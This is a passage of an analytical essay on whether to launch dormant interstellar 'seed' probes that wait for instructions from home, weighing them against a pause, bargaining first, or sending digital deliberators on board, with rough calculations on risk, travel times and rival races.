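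People might instead decide to leave most of space untouched. Home could order the seeds to dismantle themselves, leaving little behind except a few mined asteroids. But the empty systems would stay untouched only while nobody else wanted them. To protect them, home would have to keep the seeds there as guards, perhaps for as long as the stars shine. At the earlier failure rate of 10⁻¹⁷ per seed per year, about 1,000 of a galaxy's 10¹¹ guards would break their rules within a billion years, so the guards would also endanger the systems they protect.

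If people decide to divide space among many groups, home can sign an order that transfers some of the seeds to each group's keys, even if the group did not exist at launch. To make the shares equal, each group could receive a similar mix of distances as well as the same number of stars, because a group whose stars are 10,000 light-years away has to wait ten times as long to use them as a group whose stars are 1,000 light-years away. After the transfer, home has no authority over those seeds, so it can't take the stars back by message if a group turns out to be a tyranny. Home could keep some control by leasing the systems, but a group with a star's whole output might refuse to give the star back when the lease ends.

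If home concludes that nobody should ever have expanded, it cannot fully undo the launch. It can order the seeds to stop, and a seed still in flight can fly past its star without touching it. An order sent after 1,000 years of deliberation would arrive in time for every seed travelling at half the speed of light to a star more than 1,000 light-years away, but almost every seed sent within the galaxy at 99 per cent of light speed would land before the order reached it.

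How much this matters depends on why people reached that conclusion. If they feared that developed systems would contain vast suffering, dismantling the seeds removes nearly all of the danger, as long as the seeds carry out the order. If they objected to disturbing alien life or frightening other groups into a race, some of the harm has already happened. If they thought it wrong for a civilization to reach beyond its own star at all, dismantling the seeds cannot undo that wrong.

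### The case that seeds preserve choice

Defenders can point out that dormant seeds serve the first and third conclusions almost completely and the second fairly well. A probe that develops its system on arrival serves only the conclusion its builders programmed into it.

Seeds may also protect deliberation, because groups that have them in place lose less by continuing to think. Rival fleets may then face each other for a long time, but neither side has had to commit its stars to a particular purpose.

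The scheme resembles what others expect colonizers to do anyway. Forethought describes small, fast spacecraft that would carry an AGI and tiny robots, build an industrial base, and put up an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If colonizers will build such a receiver in any case, postponing the choice of aims takes little extra equipment, but the builders also have to make the probe hold back until instructions arrive.

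### The case that they do not

If people deliberate for any ordinary length of time, every seed in range can still receive an order to dismantle itself, so critics are only partly right that nobody can recall a seed once it has left. Their objection is stronger for a seed that does not obey, because people at home can stop it only by force. A craft at 99 per cent of light speed that leaves a century after a half-speed seed catches it about 101 light-years away. If the seed flies at 99 per cent and the pursuer at 99.9, with the same delay, they meet after about 11,000 light-years. Builders who want to be able to recall their seeds physically could launch them slowly and give each one a beacon, since a small dark craft would be very hard to find. However, a rival could easily pass slow seeds and could use the beacons to locate them.

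Owning stars may also change how people at home see the decision. Before the launch, nobody would have to give anything up to leave the galaxy untouched. Once each group owns a million stars, the same proposal looks like confiscation, and the people with the most to lose will probably have the most influence over the debate. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica before governments agreed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. The treaty froze those claims without cancelling them, and all seven countries still maintain them.

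Defenders can draw the opposite lesson from Antarctica, where claims on paper have coexisted with decades of restraint. They can also propose that no group own any particular star until deliberation ends. People who do not know which or how many stars they will receive have less reason to argue for a rule that favours them. This helps only if they trust whoever controls the common fleet, and a group that expects to do well may refuse to join.

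Rivals may see the launch as a seizure whatever the senders intend. A seed differs from a colonizing probe mainly in its software, which outsiders cannot inspect after launch, and even a seed that works as its senders claim keeps others away from its star. *Better Futures* suggests that new laws or treaties could make any journey beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only if inspectors verify that it is for science and not for acquiring resources. Forethought credits this idea to Ord and hopes to delay settlement to keep options open. Dormant seeds would need international agreement, because their purpose is to hold resources and they could not meet the scientific condition.

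The defenders reply that groups could launch together after the inspections described earlier. But groups that can agree on a joint fleet may also be able to agree that nobody launches yet. A joint fleet would then be useful mostly against outsiders, or against members who might later break a ban.

Any attempt to keep options open, including a ban, may require measures that themselves risk lock-in. Critics of the long reflection already worry about the authority that would enforce it, and the seed scheme needs a similar authority to guard the keys, test the seeds and prevent unauthorized launches. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that people may need some lasting stability to keep bad values from taking over for good. That is a reason to accept a strong institution with a narrow task, an end date and several independent holders of power, but not to trust that it will keep to its limits.

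### The argument from precaution

*The Case Against The Stars* makes the most direct argument against any irreversible launch. According to the book, nobody should perform an action now if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The action is effectively irreversible.
2. It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe.
3. People cannot reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
4. They can postpone the action without giving up comparable benefits.

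The book claims that starting irreversible settlement of space meets all four, so nobody should do it now. Caleb has no similar objection to settlement within the solar system, which he thinks people may be able to govern more reliably. Others object to settlement more broadly. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney's 2020 book argues that human expansion into space is an existential risk, and disputes the common view that it makes humanity safer.

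Defenders of dormant seeds can dispute the first condition only by assuming that a seed will dismantle itself when told to, and that obedience is in doubt. They can hardly deny the second, because a shared design fault could wake every seed, and anyone who seized control at home could give them all the same terrible order. The third may stop holding if engineers learn to demonstrate that the restraint works. Nobody can do so today, and by the earlier estimates testing alone never could.

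The fourth condition depends on whether there are rivals. If there are none, it holds almost perfectly, because cosmic expansion puts so little out of reach each year. The argument from precaution then looks sound, and nobody should launch seeds yet. If a rival is about to take the stars and keep them, waiting also has irreversible effects, because nobody can recover what is lost.

A rough calculation shows that the acceptable risk of launching seeds depends heavily on rivals. Suppose that without seeds there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival permanently takes half of everything and uses it for nothing worthwhile. If seeds would certainly prevent this, launching them is worth up to a 5 per cent risk of ruining the whole outcome. By comparison, the acceptable risk is only about 1 in 5 million if the seeds' sole benefit is to avoid losses to cosmic expansion during a 1,000-year deliberation.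 If the launch frightens others into racing, so that the chance of the rival's takeover falls only to 5 per cent, the acceptable risk is about 2.5 per cent. And if the launch starts a race that would not otherwise have happened, it may leave its senders worse off even if every seed works perfectly.

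## How seeds compare with waiting and with sending the deliberators along

Seeds were only one item on the list that the commenter put to Christiano. Competitors could instead agree to pause, finish bargaining before anyone left, or put minds on the ships to decide what to do on arrival. Christiano said he was basically optimistic about all of these, and added an arrangement of his own in which people buy a share of every ship. (Except where a source is named, the calculations in this section and the judgements on the three cases are the reference's own.)

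### Pausing, or bargaining first

In a pause, every group that could reach the stars agrees not to launch until people have finished deliberating. Nobody has to build a machine that can stay dormant for thousands of years, but every such group has to keep the agreement throughout. A group can send seeds, by contrast, without anyone else's agreement.

Christiano calls a pause a "tall order" in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the essay that started the exchange. A pause would have to stop war and any economic growth that could later give one side an advantage. A ban on interstellar launches alone would not do this. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by grabbing unowned resources inside the solar system.

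In *Space governance*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours doubts that serious delays are always feasible, because companies want the profits from space and governments fear that their adversaries will dominate it. It sees more promise in settling certain rules early, such as how to allocate property and restrict weapons. This is close to the commenter's option of bargaining first, in which the parties agree who gets what and each can keep thinking about what to do with its share.

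Christiano expects a "grand compromise" of this kind before anyone leaves. He also thinks people would struggle to understand space settlement well enough to agree directly on a fair division. They might do better to agree on a procedure that can handle surprises. Either way, somebody has to enforce the bargain after the ships have gone, and Forethought gives that job to its nightwatchmen.

A reader of Forethought's nightwatchman proposal suggested a pause during which people experiment as well as think. Society would multiply each person's resources by ten, see what went wrong, and repeat, instead of giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe at once. About seven more steps would bring people to their share of the energy collectors around the Sun, and by then they would know much more about which failures to guard against. The plan still needs an authority that can stop people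 from skipping steps.

### Sending the deliberators

An owner could put a digital copy of their own brain, or a very good predictive model of it, on each ship. The copy would decide what to do with the star, even if an attacker had captured home or a disaster had destroyed it. Seeds do not require copying a mind or relying on one mind to decide well without critics, though an owner who sent a copy of themselves could reduce the second problem by also sending copies of everyone they might want to consult.

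Running minds in flight would take a large ship. Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter, whose estimates Centauri Dreams reports, put the computing power of a human brain at 10²⁰ operations per second. They extrapolate from an existing supercomputer that performs 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per kilogram. Without improvement on that machine, a computer running one mind would weigh four million tonnes. Even if 10¹⁵ operations per second were enough, it would weigh 40 tonnes, more than the whole craft that Armstrong and Sandberg would send at half the speed of light.

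Minds could travel with much less energy as stored data, with the ship building computers after it lands. If each mind takes up a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) and a gram of storage holds 10²³ bits, copies of eight billion people weigh about 640 grams. Adding them to the 30-gram replicator would multiply the launch energy by about 22. If the computers were as efficient as a brain, which uses about 20 watts, 53 square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun could run all eight billion at normal speed. They could debate on site within the 1,000 square kilometres allotted to a dormant seed in the earlier example.

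Deliberating on board saves little time. The table shows the year development can begin at a star 1,000 light-years away, assuming deliberation takes 1,000 years wherever it happens.

| Arrangement | Ship at 50% of light speed | Ship at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, deliberate, then launch | 3,000 | 2,010 |
| Seeds with a message from home | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deliberation on board from launch | 2,000 | 1,868 |
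| Deliberation on board after landing | 3,000 | 2,010 |

A ship whose minds start thinking only after landing does no better than one that stayed at home until people had decided. Thinking in flight saves the fast ship only 132 years because its clocks run slow, so the journey lasts just 142 years for the minds on board. If minds run a million times faster than humans, as Christiano expects, they can do 1,000 years of thinking in about nine hours, so pausing to think before launch would cause almost no delay.

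The strongest reason to send deliberators is that they do not depend on home, but their views may diverge from those at home. Two colonies that began with identical copies would have different experiences and might reach incompatible conclusions.

In the commenter's most ambitious option, the minds on each ship would work out what bargain people would have struck on Earth and then carry it out. A large coalition could also commit in advance to the result of a specified process that it had no time to run before launch. A calculation gives the same answer wherever anyone runs it, so ships that never exchanged a message could still act on a single agreement.

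This works only if every ship runs the same program on exactly the same starting information. If one ship adds something it learned on the way, it may get a different answer. But fixing the information at launch excludes everything people discover afterwards, and anyone who tampers with the process before launch corrupts every ship. If home survives, it can run the same process and transmit the result, which would reach a newly landed ship before the ship could finish the calculation itself at the same speed. The scheme is therefore most useful as a fallback for ships that can no longer hear from home or trust it.

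### A share of every ship

Christiano thought people could easily buy a share of every ship, or place a delegate they trusted on board. The delegate might be a copy of the AI adviser they would have used at home. It could have a vote, or only inform whoever held power. He expected the technology for delegates to come well before the technology for the fastest possible ships.

Shared ownership weakens the motive to race. Two groups with separate ships have reason to race because the first to arrive takes the star, but if each owns half of both ships, neither cares which arrives first. A group could still gain by secretly launching a ship of its own, so the groups would still need to watch for launches.

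Delegates could also make agreements easier to enforce. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth runs computations that Andy in Andromeda values, in return for Andy running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps running Andy's computations for about two million years before he finds out. If each of them had a delegate in both galaxies, the delegates could check the work locally.

A delegate still needs a way to defend its share. If one group owns 90 per cent of a ship and controls its machinery, the delegate for the other 10 per cent can rely only on the majority's goodwill once the ship is far from any court. *On owning galaxies*, a forum post, questions the idea that today's property rights will turn into ownership of galaxies after a sudden leap in AI, and attributes that expectation to a lack of imagination. A nightwatchman could protect minority owners, but Forethought would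 probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman enforced only its narrow code.

### How urgent a launch would be

Christiano estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the total value, but he gave no calculation. His figure is five times Ord's estimate of the yearly loss to cosmic expansion alone. At Christiano's rate, using the stars one per cent better would justify waiting ten million years.

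The improvement may be much larger than that. In replies to his essay, Christiano guessed that people would lose about 10 per cent of the future's potential value through fairly easy failures of deliberation and another 10 per cent through hard ones. On his figures, halving the loss from easy failures would make up for a delay of 50 million years. Wei Dai, who commented on the essay, thought the total loss could easily exceed 50 per cent. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, another forum post, argues that missing even one important moral issue could lose nearly all of the value, so people should spend a long time on ethics, with help from superintelligent AI philosophers, before they take over space.

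Longer deliberation is not necessarily better. Dai suspected that competition has kept human reasoning on course, and that without it standards of argument might drift as fashions do. Christiano agreed that competition provides a check, but saw little evidence that societies would slide backwards permanently. If Dai is right, the home civilization could go wrong while its seeds waited, and its instructions would then spread the mistake to every star. If any deliberating community has a 20 per cent chance of failing badly, there is a 20 per cent chance of losing everything with seeds, whereas about 20 of 100 ships that deliberate independently would fail. The average loss is the same, so sending deliberators mainly helps those who want to avoid total failure. It helps less if the ships carry copies of the same people.

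Urgency also depends on who deliberates, because biological humans might take longer to deliberate than to build the first ships. Since Christiano thought the seed scheme unlikely, the commenter inferred that he expected an enforced worldwide pause. Christiano agreed that human deliberation would have to come late. He expected strong global coordination before anyone colonized space, but did not know whether a pause would last long enough for biological humans to contribute much.

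The commenter also suggested why a late start might matter little. If journeys take thousands of years, arrival times may vary by thousands of years. Suppose two ships' travel times are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the same 2,000-year range. A ship that leaves a century after its rival still has a 45 per cent chance of arriving first, compared with 50 per cent if they leave together. The argument fails if engineers can predict arrival times closely, as they probably could for a craft that coasts at a chosen speed.

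In a separate online discussion that began with AI welfare, one participant expected rival powers to rush the decision about what to do with space. Another replied that slightly faster probes launched a few years later could beat the rushed ones. The first agreed that this left the outcome unclear, but thought people would probably learn to build probes that fly just below light speed before they worked out what to do with the cosmos. Powers in a race would then have to launch as soon as they could, with values they would reject given more time. They would also use most of their computing power to try to win, leaving little for moral philosophy.

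Both can be right, depending on the distance. If the rushed probe flies at 99 per cent of light speed and a better one leaves three years later at 99.9 per cent, the better one arrives first at any star more than about 330 light-years away. On a trip to Alpha Centauri, the better probe saves only two weeks, so the rushed one arrives first. The first participant was also imagining probes that already flew about as fast as physics allows, which would leave almost no room for a faster successor.

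Seeds address only part of the first participant's worry. A power in a race could launch them without deciding what to do with the stars, then think more calmly after claiming them. But it would still have to write the launch rules in a hurry, including whom the seeds obey, and it would have less time to make their restraint reliable. Seeds also wouldn't make anyone use the extra time well. The same participant expected most governments to skip a long reflection unless someone persuaded them otherwise, and doubted that superintelligent advisers would necessarily be good at philosophy.

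### One coordinated civilization

A civilization without rivals does best to deliberate before it launches. Sending seeds first would save time and keep more galaxies within reach, but these gains are very small compared with the risk of a fault shared by the whole fleet.

The case for a pause depends on the coordination lasting. Suppose that seeds have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining everything, and that a broken pause would lose half of everything, which seeds would have prevented. The pause is then better if its chance of breaking is below 1 in 500. If deliberation takes 1,000 years, the risk of breaking must stay below about 1 in 500,000 per year. If it takes ten years, the limit is about 1 in 5,000 per year. Fast deliberation therefore makes a pause much easier to justify, and a civilization that insists on slow human deliberation has more reason to consider seeds.

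Fear of a disaster at home is another reason to launch early, but dormant seeds would be a poor backup. If they wait forever, nobody uses the star systems they hold. A few ships carrying deliberators would be a better backup, provided the deliberators woke only once home was gone.

### Two rival powers at home

Suppose two equal powers would each get half of the stars if they agreed on terms before launching. A power that launched alone and in secret would get 80 per cent and leave the other with 20. If both raced, they would waste a fifth of the total on speed and get 40 per cent each. Each power does better by launching, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the agreement to a race.

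Seeds do not remove that temptation. They let both powers postpone the choice of what to do with their stars, but the race still wastes a fifth of the total. If each power could see a launch in time to respond, so that a cheat ended up with only 45 per cent, neither would gain by cheating any longer. The powers would then do best to bargain first and send a shared fleet with delegates from both sides.

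The choice therefore depends mainly on whether each side can detect and answer a secret launch. This may become harder as they grow. Launching even a 35-ton craft at half light speed takes more energy than anyone could easily hide today, but a power with a large swarm of solar collectors could hide it far more easily. If the two sides cannot check on each other, separate fleets of seeds are probably the best option left, since each side can protect its claims without deciding yet how to use them. In that case, they may also need to strike their bargain on Earth before launching, because their seeds could otherwise land in the same systems and start an arms race.

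The powers may not have long to bargain. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, points out that robotic industry that doubled 12 times in a year would grow 4,096-fold, so a rival one year behind might never catch up. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a million-tonne colony that doubled every month could dismantle Mercury in about four years. Ten years of human deliberation would be too slow for that race. AI delegates might reach agreements quickly enough, and this could leave the human owners free to think about their shares afterwards.

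### Possible alien competitors

According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), David Kipping has extended Tipler's argument, which is based on the absence of alien probes, to expansion between galaxies. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* summarises another explanation for the silence, the "grabby aliens" model, in which expanding civilizations are so rare and young that their light has not yet reached us. In this model, others may emerge within hundreds of millions of years.

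If that is roughly right, aliens give us little reason to hurry. Suppose another civilization starts expanding today from 500 million light-years away. If we also start today and both sides travel at almost light speed, we meet halfway, ignoring the expansion of space. Waiting 1,000 years moves that border 500 light-years towards us, or 0.0002 per cent of the distance to it, and waiting a million years moves it 0.2 per cent.

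The result depends on how far away the nearest competitor is. If it were only 10,000 light-years away, the same 1,000-year wait would move the border by a tenth of the distance, and early seeds might be worthwhile. But aliens that close, expanding at nearly light speed, would reach the solar system within about 10,000 years of starting. Since we are here and see nothing, they would have to have started in the last millionth of the galaxy's history.

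The best plan for dealing with distant aliens is to wait and then send ships that can negotiate. A seed that met aliens 250 million light-years from home would need about 500 million years to ask home a question and receive the answer. *Far coordination* proposes that all civilizations descended from Earth present a united front and honour one another's commitments, which digital signatures could help verify. Ships could do this if their deliberators left with an agreed policy on what they may promise, whereas a dormant seed could sign only what its builders had foreseen.

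### Mixed plans

One compromise is to send seeds to near targets and deliberators to targets that later messages cannot reach. For a deliberation of any ordinary length, almost no targets are out of reach, because cosmic expansion shrinks the range of messages so slowly.

Reply time is a more useful dividing line. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. A message to Alpha Centauri takes 17 times as long. Even the nearest seeds therefore need some authority to handle emergencies, while a distant ship needs minds that can settle questions nobody at home considered.

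A seed could also carry deliberators as stored data and wake them only if home told it to, if home fell silent for long enough, or if it met aliens. Home could still choose the star's purpose, and the deliberators could decide if home no longer could. The added danger is that anyone who faked one of those conditions could wake minds with the power to decide.

Builders could also spread the decisions over time. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* reports a plan to allocate 10 per cent of space resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. The post itself suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick, to a later competition or civic process. With seeds travelling at half light speed, people could decide about the shell that begins 1,000 light-years away as late as year 1,000, and about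 the next as late as year 2,000, without delaying development in either. At 99 per cent of light speed, they would have about ten years to decide about the first of these and 20 for the next.

Rival powers might prefer to build their seeds but keep them at home as a reserve, with each side promising to launch only if the other did. A side that broke the pause with craft travelling at half the speed of light would gain little if the other's reserve could leave within a year at 80 per cent of light speed. The reserve would arrive first at every star more than about 1.3 light-years away, which includes every star except the Sun. If both sides' ships were equally fast, the reserve would reach the first side's targets a year late and would have to go elsewhere. A false alarm could also end the pause, because a side that mistook some other burst of energy for a launch would send its own fleet.
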